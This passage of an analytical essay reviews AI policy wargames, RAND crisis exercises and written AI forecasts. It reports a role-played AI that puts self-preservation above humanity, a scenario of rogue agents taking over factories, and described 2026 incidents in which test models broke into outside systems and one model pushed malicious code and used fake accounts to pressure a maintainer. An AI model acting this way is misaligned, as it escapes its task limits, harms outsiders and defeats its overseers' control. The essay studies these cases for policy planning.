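The players' refusal to delay is better evidence, because the facilitators offered them the choice. By the earlier calculation for outcomes that never happen, zero delays in 43 independent games would mean the chance of a delay is plausibly at most 6.7% per game. The real limit is higher, because some games ended before anyone had an AI to release and the same three people ran all 43.

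The players' backgrounds make the result more surprising. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. All five conference games took place at effective altruism meetings, and many people in that movement worry about catastrophic risks from AI. One would expect such people to delay more readily than the average executive.

But they were playing executives, and the facilitators had asked them to be realistic. People who think AI companies are reckless will play them as reckless, so the games may show what this community believes about the companies rather than what the companies would do. A team that has spent five hours pursuing a victory condition also has little reason to wait on the last turn, because the game ends before the players face the consequences. A real company would have to face them, though it might also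 fear that a rival would release first.

The findings about China are the weakest, because most of the players came from Europe and North America and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Even the naval officers who played Japan at Newport mostly fought like Americans. In the AI games, China was usually more predictable than the United States and at least as careful about safety. The facilitators say that over the years they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

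Four of the games were for AI companies and seven for research institutes or campaign groups, so some people with influence have played. The facilitators think the game made players take the possibility of rapid change more seriously, but they report no resulting policy changes. In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted to show the game to people in Washington, especially in the Trump administration.

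### Giving the AI a player

In Intelligence Rising, teams compete for advanced AI. In the exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI is also a character. The group bases the pace of its exercise on *AI 2027*, its forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2027.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. Of the dozen or so people around the table, two played the US president and his chief of staff, and one represented everybody who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training its successors. Dice determined the AI's values at the start. Adler's AI wasn't evil, but it would preserve itself if that conflicted with doing what was right for humanity.

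Adler points out that no human player can plan as well as a superintelligence. Organisers can compensate by ruling that the AI's schemes work better than the player's ideas deserve, but then they are deciding how powerful the AI is. For example, one participant in two of these exercises saw the AI gain great influence by advising everyone important, and wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. Another player complained that the results depended on an organiser's rushed rulings.

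The first participant's two exercises ended very differently. In one, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent power, and it wouldn't accept either a catastrophe or American dominance. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily.

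The player's explanation was that the United States had more bargaining power because it had more computing power and influence. If the United States offered a pause, China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits, because otherwise the United States would probably win the race. When China offered the pause, it had little to give a stubborn United States that was already ahead. It couldn't even win over Brazil, which was afraid to oppose Washington. One organiser thought China should have pushed harder for a deal at the start, but the exercise began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time.

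Two runs can't establish that explanation. The AI's values also came from a random draw, and they could have decided both games. If they did, and half of all draws favoured the humans, a human victory in the first exercise and an AI victory in the second would occur a quarter of the time, whoever proposed the pause. The organisers could test the explanation by fixing the AI's values and playing each version several times, a design Bartels calls an alternative conditions game.

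The reasoning is still worth taking seriously, because anyone can check it without trusting the dice. It also suggests why a careful China does so much good in Intelligence Rising, where China's bloc can win the race and then apply its own safety standards. In the other exercise, China starts so far behind that its caution hardly affects what the Americans build. Whether a cautious China is enough to make the race safe therefore depends heavily on how far behind the designers place it.

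### Would the losing side really attack?

At one point in the exercise with a cautious China, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's computing power. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could do this to the other without nuclear weapons, because each would have to hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland. The attacker would also need reliable intelligence about its rival's progress, and there is no obvious threshold at which to strike.

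RAND was criticising the idea that the two powers could deter each other from racing by threatening such attacks. Its objection also gives reason to doubt the pattern of military attacks in Intelligence Rising, which reduces the problem of finding and destroying hundreds of buildings to a single score for hard power. The objection applies less to the cyber attacks, which can stop the work in a building without destroying it. A frightened government might also attack despite poor odds, as Japan's did in 1941.

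A RAND paper of June 2026, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, studies the same question with mathematics instead of players. It treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow richest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first make this worse. Cooperation can become possible when the model includes the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both countries.

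The table gives one country's payoff in an invented example, first without the shared risk and then with it. In the second case, each country that chooses sabotage adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would lower each country's payoff by 10.

| Own choice | No shared risk, rival cooperates | No shared risk, rival sabotages | Shared risk, rival cooperates | Shared risk, rival sabotages |
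|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Sabotage | 4 | 1 | 2 | −3 |

Sabotage always scores one point more than cooperation when the shared risk is left out, and one point less when it is included. The better choice changes when sabotage adds 10 percentage points to that risk. Leaders will sabotage if they believe it adds less than that and cooperate if they believe it adds more. Nobody knows the real figure, and two governments could easily disagree about it. If one thinks it is 5 percentage points and the other thinks it is 20, the first will sabotage a country that is trying to cooperate.

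RAND has also designed a game for people to play on this subject. Breakwater, which it published in April 2026 in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, has two players. That fits Armstrong's advice, and two people can play a short game many times. It also leaves no seat for the companies, whose secret research caused much of the trouble in Intelligence Rising. (RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of exercises about the aftermath of sudden AI breakthroughs as well, but those mostly concern how officials react to a crisis.)

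### The race in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet check the last turns of Intelligence Rising against real events, because no AI has changed society as much as the steam engine did. The earlier turns are easier to check.

| Pattern in the games | Did the rules encourage it? | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers reach the top together | Yes, through two-year turns | Untested, but the leaders are close |
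| Teams steal each other's research | Yes, cyber power is a main resource | Partly right |
| Companies side with their own governments | Partly | Partly right |
| A change of US president disrupts AI policy | Yes, through regular elections | Right |
| The losing side attacks | Partly, through simple rules for war | Hasn't happened |
| Teams break agreements to slow down | Partly, since the facilitator invites them to | Untested |
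| Nobody delays the most advanced AI | Partly, because the session ends | Untested |

Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one scale of ability, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied. The best downloadable Chinese models were some months behind. In a game with two-year turns, these companies would all count as level.

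Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a team in the original game. The designers had picked Microsoft partly because it had invested in OpenAI, and they admit that they treated start-ups as outside shocks when start-ups were leading the field. The game was more accurate about the speed of progress. In 2019 the designers had made AI advance faster than they expected, partly so that the politics would still be familiar when the most advanced AI arrived. By 2024 they found that this exaggerated pace had been closer to reality than their forecasts.

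The United States and China have been less clearly divided than the blocs in the games. The American team in the Paris game cut off all chip exports, while the real government has loosened some chip controls and tightened others, and China has suspended some of its own. The American chipmaker Nvidia wanted to sell to China, but the game had no chipmaker's team to argue for exports, and its American companies mostly wanted favours from Washington.

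The games match events in American politics better. Gruetzemacher told Axios in early 2025 that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that "that's exactly what we're seeing right now". President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. But this was easy to predict by the time of the last of the 43 games, because the Republican Party had promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform.

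Theft has happened, though not quite as the games suggest. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the chips and software Google uses to train AI. He took the files as an insider while secretly working with Chinese companies. A year earlier, OpenAI had said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained a model on the output of OpenAI's own, allegedly by asking a public product a great many questions. Neither case involved a stolen copy of a finished model, and a player who bought more cyber power would not have been guarding against either method.

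Developers also began to call for a slower race. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

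These calls are consistent with the games, in which at least one team nearly always argued for safety. Companies in the games tried to avoid paying for safety alone and asked governments to share or coordinate the cost. A law that binds every developer would have much the same effect. A company might want such a law because it is worried about safety or because it wants its rivals to slow down, and its public appeal would look the same in either case. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator can check a team's secret research to see whether it is keeping its word. Amodei's plan would also put outside evaluators inside the companies, which would let a government check some of this too.

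## How do policymakers respond to a simulated AI crisis?

Intelligence Rising ends soon after somebody builds the most advanced AI. The "Day After AGI" exercises, run by RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, begin closer to that point. Players learn that an AI crisis has started and must advise the US president on how to respond.

### A two-hour meeting

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's format, which recreates a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. Ten to 16 players take the officials' roles, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefs them on the crisis, the players ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action.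 In the second turn, the organisers advance the scenario, usually by making the crisis worse, and the meeting resumes. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response and, in some runs, what could have prevented the crisis. An exercise takes two hours and players don't need to prepare, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

RAND normally sets the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that the rest of the world has hardly changed. Players represent their departments' interests but don't have to imitate any real official, and nobody plays China, the AI companies or the AI.

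Notetakers record the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished someone had written. RAND's Rich Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND reasons that nobody knows enough about AGI's effects to make most of the policy in advance, so US policy will probably develop through crises, which officials can at least prepare for.

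In October 2025 Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 people per run if each lasted about two hours. By mid-2026 RAND reported hundreds of runs. The first published after-action report covered the Two Moonshots scenario, and reports on Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and others followed.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario. At the start, US intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

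Players needed to know whether either claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to assess the most advanced AI at home and abroad, and to have an agreed way of working with the companies that build it. They also debated what was holding those companies back. Many recommended investment and looser energy rules. Players also identified government data, some of it classified, that the companies might use.

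Players disagreed most about how much it would matter if China reached AGI first. Those who expected the leader to gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Other players, who cared more about the threat AI itself might pose to humanity, were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

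Each player's advice also depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Some people use the term for AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person, and others for a system that would quickly go on to become superhuman. If AGI only matches people, the government may have months to check the company's claim and consult its allies. If AGI can soon improve itself far beyond that, a lead of a few months might become permanent, and waiting for a proper assessment could be the worst option. Players who agreed on every fact in the briefing could therefore give opposite advice.

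The exercise couldn't settle which of them was right. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues against the idea that whoever builds AGI first will dominate. A country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail. This is a good reason to distrust claims that the first week will decide everything. The argument is weaker for AI that can rapidly improve itself, because such a system might also be good at finding uses for its abilities.

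### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran an AI crisis scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In it, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

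In the first turn, players argued about who was behind the attack. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and they would want to act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want an international coalition, preferably including China. If it was rogue AI, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks before the AI agents spread. The United States can't mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess could rule out the right response. Players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications. Fear of another attack pushed them towards more drastic measures.

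In all four runs the players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were vulnerable, and they would need help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign. In the second turn they wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group realised the agents had probably compromised the telephone networks it planned to use. In two runs players disagreed about what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to help destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. All four groups wanted a back channel to China to be set up before any crisis.

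The scenario's design prompted some of these findings. RAND withheld the attacker's identity and asked players how they would respond without it, so they were bound to say that identifying attackers quickly is important. Players who have just heard about infected robots will also ask for a way to turn robots off. The conflict between possible responses is the more useful finding because players worked it out for themselves.

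It also matters who played. RAND's breakdown lists 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND or elsewhere. All the players in one run were officials, while nine of the 12 in another were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues often report what happened in "all exercises", but they don't say whether officials and analysts reacted differently. RAND also sought out officials who already worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, but a real Principals Committee would probably include people who had given the subject little thought.

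### A pandemic and mass unemployment

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of an exercise with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, and it causes a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

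Players disagreed about whether AI makes an existing biological threat somewhat worse or changes it completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. If AI mainly helps a few groups that are already capable, intelligence agencies can watch those groups, but if it lets many more people build a biological weapon, there will be too many to watch and restricting the models looks more attractive. Restrictions also slow science and business, and players disagreed about how much of that to accept. It was also unclear when the United States should threaten or use force.

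Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That choice is sensible partly because it avoids the argument about AI. A warning system helps whether a virus comes from a state, a terrorist group, a laboratory accident or nature.

The largest published set of runs is about the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026, using its Economic Crisis scenario and its Business and Civil Society scenario. The players came from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job faster than existing support could handle. RAND's main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

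All 26 games started from a scenario in which advanced AI causes severe economic disruption, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether AI will cause it. The games are better evidence about unemployment support, because players from different backgrounds looked for support that would work quickly enough and couldn't find any.

### Canada and Europe

Most governments, unlike the American one, have no legal authority over the leading American AI companies. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a one-day workshop on what such a government should prepare for. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a research institute, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five possible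 versions of 2030 that participants considered. The organisers built these from three uncertainties: how quickly AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are near the front.

| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Criminals and others misuse AI | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI, short of AGI | People gradually lose control of decisions | Manage the disruption, coordinate regulation |
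| Several controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | The end of humanity | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

The workshop's "overarching finding" was that governments must prepare for all these futures, including superintelligence within five years. But the organisers had put superintelligence in three of the five scenarios, so this was more an assumption of the exercise than a result. Using several scenarios rather than one does show that good advice for one future may be bad for another. Promoting AI everywhere makes sense if progress stalls, but in the next scenario it would speed up the loss of human control. Strong cyber defences are useful in nearly all the scenarios.

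Participants also recommended that no country develop AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. RAND's format is poorly suited to testing that idea because the exercise starts after prevention has failed, so players can discuss it only if the facilitator asks them to look back. Canada couldn't impose such a rule, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that if the leading powers won't cooperate, other governments could lay the foundations of agreements that those powers could join later.

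RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes cyberattack exercises that RAND ran with European players. In the second turn, a highly capable open-weight model began to spread. Anyone can download and run such a model, so its developer can't easily monitor how people use it. Players suggested restricting access to the AI and simulating attacks on critical systems to find weak points. Only the simulated attacks would still help once copies of the model were widely available. Players also had to decide whether to share intelligence about the threat with a few trusted allies or with everyone, including potential adversaries.

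### Exercises inside AI companies

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios but said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement supports the claim that the exercises exist, but not the emphasis on a public revolt, for which Curi relies on unnamed sources.

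Curi describes these exercises as mainly about politics. The executives believe that Congress won't pass AI regulation now but might after a catastrophe, so they are hurrying to brief members and influence the laws that would follow. They expected Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly but struggle to do it, because much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure and people have already downloaded too many capable models for a ban to reach them all. RAND's economic scenarios are nearly the opposite, since the damage in them comes from AI that works too well.

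In *The Day After 2*, a response to Curi's article, Lawson (2026) argues that people have used the same script about cyberattacks for thirty years. In this script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics, and Washington acts only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario persuades it to act first. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, on the grounds that serious people are worried enough to rehearse for it.

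Lawson is right that rehearsing a disaster doesn't make it more likely. The criticism also applies to RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, where players also worried about public panic, though the exercise couldn't show whether the public would panic. But by October 2026, anyone worried about AI and hacking could point to real incidents. Many of Curi's sources expected a major event within six to 12 months, so it should be clear by October 2027 whether they were right.

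### What happened in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The players in Two Moonshots had wanted a way to check a company's claims about its own AI, which would have been useful to the government in this case. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. RAND's scenario was less accurate about the company's behaviour. Its fictional company went to Washington for support, while Anthropic decided for itself who could use the model.

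In July, OpenAI revealed that models taking a hacking test had found a way onto the internet. To complete the test, the models used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into outside systems. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar intrusions by models from Meta and Google.

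These incidents are the closest real counterpart to Robot Insurgency.

| | Robot Insurgency | Incidents disclosed in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agents came from | Unknown | Tests of American companies' models |
| What they were trying to do | Unknown | Complete the tasks in those tests |
| How the public learned the cause | Not part of the scenario | The developers disclosed it |
| Scale | 26 deaths, agents spreading worldwide | Break-ins at particular organisations |

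RAND's usual horizon of 12 to 18 months was about right, since the break-ins came to light roughly 15 months after the first run, although this scenario's own timetable put the attack earlier, in late 2025 or early 2026. RAND was also right that agents could attack outside systems without anyone intending it. The scenario exaggerated the scale, as crisis scenarios usually do, and made the agents more mysterious than the real ones. Anthropic found that its models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they were doing. An official who wanted to know a real agent's motives could have started by asking the company for its records.

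The players in RAND's exercise also suspected China first and discussed its involvement in every run, but the agents that escaped in 2026 belonged to American companies. The same mismatch arose in Washington that summer. On 21 July, the same month as OpenAI's announcement, CSIS ran a tabletop exercise for members of two House committees, one of which deals only with competition with China. CSIS justified the exercise by citing both OpenAI's escaped models and China's ambitions in AI.

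The crash programme in Two Moonshots doesn't fit China's behaviour well either. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but says it isn't "the North Star" for China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley. The scenario was right to have an American company reach the threshold first, since Chinese models are still some months behind American ones. But it probably overstated how single-mindedly China would pursue that threshold.

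One attack did involve Chinese AI, though none of these scenarios quite describes it. Curi reports that a hacker, allegedly from China, used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal data on tens of thousands of customers of South Korean banks. The hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data. RAND's European players had been right to worry about downloadable models. But officials would have learned little by asking which country's AI was involved, because the hacker used both Chinese and American AI.

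### Did governments build what the players asked for?

*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), also from RAND, had similarly recommended that the US government acquire more AI expertise and better access to AI, and make critical infrastructure more resilient. There has been some progress on most of these measures, but little of it is the kind of rapid response the players wanted.

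The clearest progress has been toward talks with China. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI at their meeting in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In August CNAS was still urging Washington to create diplomatic channels on AI with China and to put AGI on the agenda. Even a working channel for routine talks may be of little use during an overnight cyberattack.

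On analysing AI quickly, Britain has a government body that can do it, the AI Security Institute. In July 2026, during one of the institute's own tests, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who ran it. The institute replayed the scenario to find out why, and published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October. This is the kind of investigation that Robot Insurgency's players wanted. They had a week between turns, though, whereas the institute published about three months after its test. (It may have had useful answers sooner.)

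Mehta (2026) argued in *Out of Bounds* that OpenAI's incident had exposed deep flaws in the companies' security and in government oversight of AI. CNAS was still asking the US government for a technically sophisticated way to track progress towards AGI ten months after RAND published the same request from Two Moonshots. Some members of Congress from both parties support a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI, similar to the shutdown switches RAND's players discussed. Curi notes that experts doubt anyone could turn off every AI system.

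The European Union has gone further in law, with an AI Act that since August 2026 has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers, The Next Web reported that month. By December, the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escaped agents, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg. These investigations may improve future security, but they would start five months after the incident, too late to help contain it.

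Companies have taken some of the other steps. RAND's players had wanted the government to organise work to strengthen infrastructure, and Anthropic did some of that work when it gave organisations Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software. None of the accounts of these steps credits an exercise. The real incidents are a simpler explanation for most of what happened after July.

### The missing opponent

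In Robot Insurgency, the agents spread around the world in the second turn regardless of what the players recommended in the first. Rex Brynen would therefore call it a structured discussion rather than a game, though RAND uses both "exercise" and "game" for the series. The format is good for finding out what officials don't know, but it can't show whether their plan would have worked.

The gap matters most for advice that depends on how others react. Robot Insurgency's players wanted ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis, but nobody played those countries, so the game couldn't test whether a threat would deter them. In Two Moonshots, some players favoured an understanding with Beijing, but no Chinese player could refuse it, demand more in return, or accept and then cheat. No one playing the American company could conceal a weakness in its model or threaten to move abroad,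 either.

An opponent could also learn to defeat the capabilities on the players' wish lists. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cyberattack is equally likely to come from China or from a rogue AI. Investigators have a test that correctly identifies 90% of rogue AI attacks but mistakes 10% of Chinese attacks for rogue AI. A result pointing to a rogue AI then has a 90% chance of being right, and the president might reasonably call Beijing for help. If China learns how the test works and disguises its attacks so that half of them pass as rogue AI, the same result has only a 64% chance of being right (0.9 ÷ 1.4). In RAND's exercise, the players received confirmation that AI agents were responsible, so they never had to consider that somebody might have planted the evidence.

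Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with changes, such as letting players identify an attacker quickly. Comparing those runs with the earlier ones could show whether this ability changes what officials recommend. To find out how long the ability would remain useful, RAND would need a Red team with time to study it and a reason to deceive Blue.

An exercise that CNAS proposed in August 2026 would need an opponent even more. CNAS wants the US government to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The timing is hard to judge because, as CNAS points out, AGI might not arrive at a distinct moment that outsiders can observe. Blue could attack a programme that was years from success, or wait until it was too late. The organisers could reproduce this uncertainty by letting Red hide its progress and giving Blue only partial intelligence. They would also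 have to let Red disperse its data centres, retaliate and strike first, because a government that expects sabotage has a reason to do all three.

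## How well have written scenarios of AI competition held up?

The exercises in the last section all started from written scenarios, but some researchers publish scenarios without asking anyone to play them. Some writers describe several futures, without assigning probabilities, so that planners can look for policies that would work in most of them. Others describe the one future they find most plausible, year by year and often with numbers.

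The first approach goes back to Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s. Kahn wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and continue, and borrowed the word "scenario" from film-making. Planners at the oil company Shell adapted his method, and their reputation for foreseeing the 1973 oil crisis made it popular with companies and governments.

### Did Shell foresee the oil crisis?

In 1972 Pierre Wack's planning team presented Shell's managers with several scenarios. In some, oil stayed cheap and plentiful, which Wack thought would take a series of miracles. In others, the exporting countries already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to pump more, and prices jumped. Wack expected the jump by about 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. It came sooner because Arab producers cut output during the October 1973 war with Israel. By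 January 1974 the price of Gulf oil had roughly quadrupled.

Wack was right about the exporters' motives but off by about two years on the date. James Akins, an oil expert at the US State Department, published a similar warning in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1973, so Shell's method wasn't needed to see the danger.

The evidence that Shell acted on the scenarios is weaker. Peter Schwartz, who later ran its scenario team, wrote in 1991 that Shell was the only big oil company emotionally prepared for the shock, and that it rose from one of the weaker of the seven majors to one of the two largest. But Wack admitted in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres had acted on the early scenarios. Shell's rise also had other possible causes, such as differences in how much oil each company lost to nationalisation. Both men had run the programme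 they were praising, and we can't know how Shell would have done without the scenarios.

### Ten endings and no odds

The Centre for Future Generations, a research institute in Brussels, names Shell among its models for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, a project it finished in April 2025. The main publication, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each.

To choose its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could change major policy decisions, then kept nine that seemed independent of one another. These included whether the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of its leading Chinese rival, and whether both governments had launched projects worth over $10 billion to win the race. The researchers treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations (2⁹). They discarded the ones they thought inconsistent, implausible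 or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

Choosing which futures to discard took a lot of judgement. The researchers ruled out an escalating race between the two governments unless AI could already speed up AI research. They also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they thought policymakers had more need to hear about misuse, not because they thought such futures unlikely. The number of bad endings among the ten is therefore not a measure of the danger.

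In the "Plateau" scenario, AI progress has largely stalled by late 2026, and defence analysts in both countries no longer expect AI to give either side a decisive military advantage. "Plateau" was right that coding agents would become routine, but wrong about the stall. "Big AI", in which China falls behind because it lacks hardware, fits events better. The centre never said which future it expected, so these results don't make the set as a whole right or wrong. The set can fairly be faulted only if something important happened that none of its scenarios would have helped anyone prepare for.

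### Why a likely story is unlikely

A single detailed forecast can fail, and usually does. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, or 10.7%.

To give the whole story an even chance, the writer would have to be about 93% sure of every step.

Readers tend to judge a detailed scenario more likely than a simpler one, because details make a story easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group's typical answer was about three times as high, although an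 invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone.

A scenario that fails as a whole may still contain many correct claims. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening regardless of the others, eight will happen on average. Graders can therefore check a scenario's claims one at a time, as long as they also consider how easy each one was to predict.

If the writer of a scenario gives probabilities, graders can use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards confidence only when it is justified, but it takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck.

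### A forecast from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, then did the same for each later year. He said he fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from his scenario. He also challenged future critics to produce something they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

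Much of what he wrote about the technology came true. He expected excitement about chatbots in 2023, with enough revenue to cover the cost of training them. He thought that by 2025 developers would care more about letting AI models run longer before answering than about making them bigger, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He also imagined researchers setting traps to see whether AIs would misbehave, then arguing over what the results meant, which they did in 2025.

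*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) gives an outside reader's verdict on 35 claims.

| Claims about | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The reader's own totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, which don't match the yearly figures.)

The reader spent about an hour on the grading, relied mainly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who went on to write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Other people would have graded some claims differently. The reader was especially impressed by the claim that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, but Collier pointed out in an interview with Kokotajlo (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, 2026) that some bigger models had appeared that year. The reader thought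 none of the claims were especially bad, but listed the claim that the excitement would fade in 2024 among those that seemed furthest off. A commenter replied that this claim was completely right.

Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so he has no real Brier score. If a grader treated each claim as a 100% forecast and ignored the nine unclear ones, he would score 7 ÷ 26 = 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. If he had put 73% on each claim, he would have scored 0.20. The 0.27 is unfair to him because he never claimed to be certain, and few people in 2021 would have given his more specific claims close to a 50% chance.

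The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That makes 48% fully right, compared with Kokotajlo's 54%, even though most of the report's forecasts looked only a year ahead. But its writers choose predictions that could easily fail, while Kokotajlo's 35 include safer ones such as "the hype is building".

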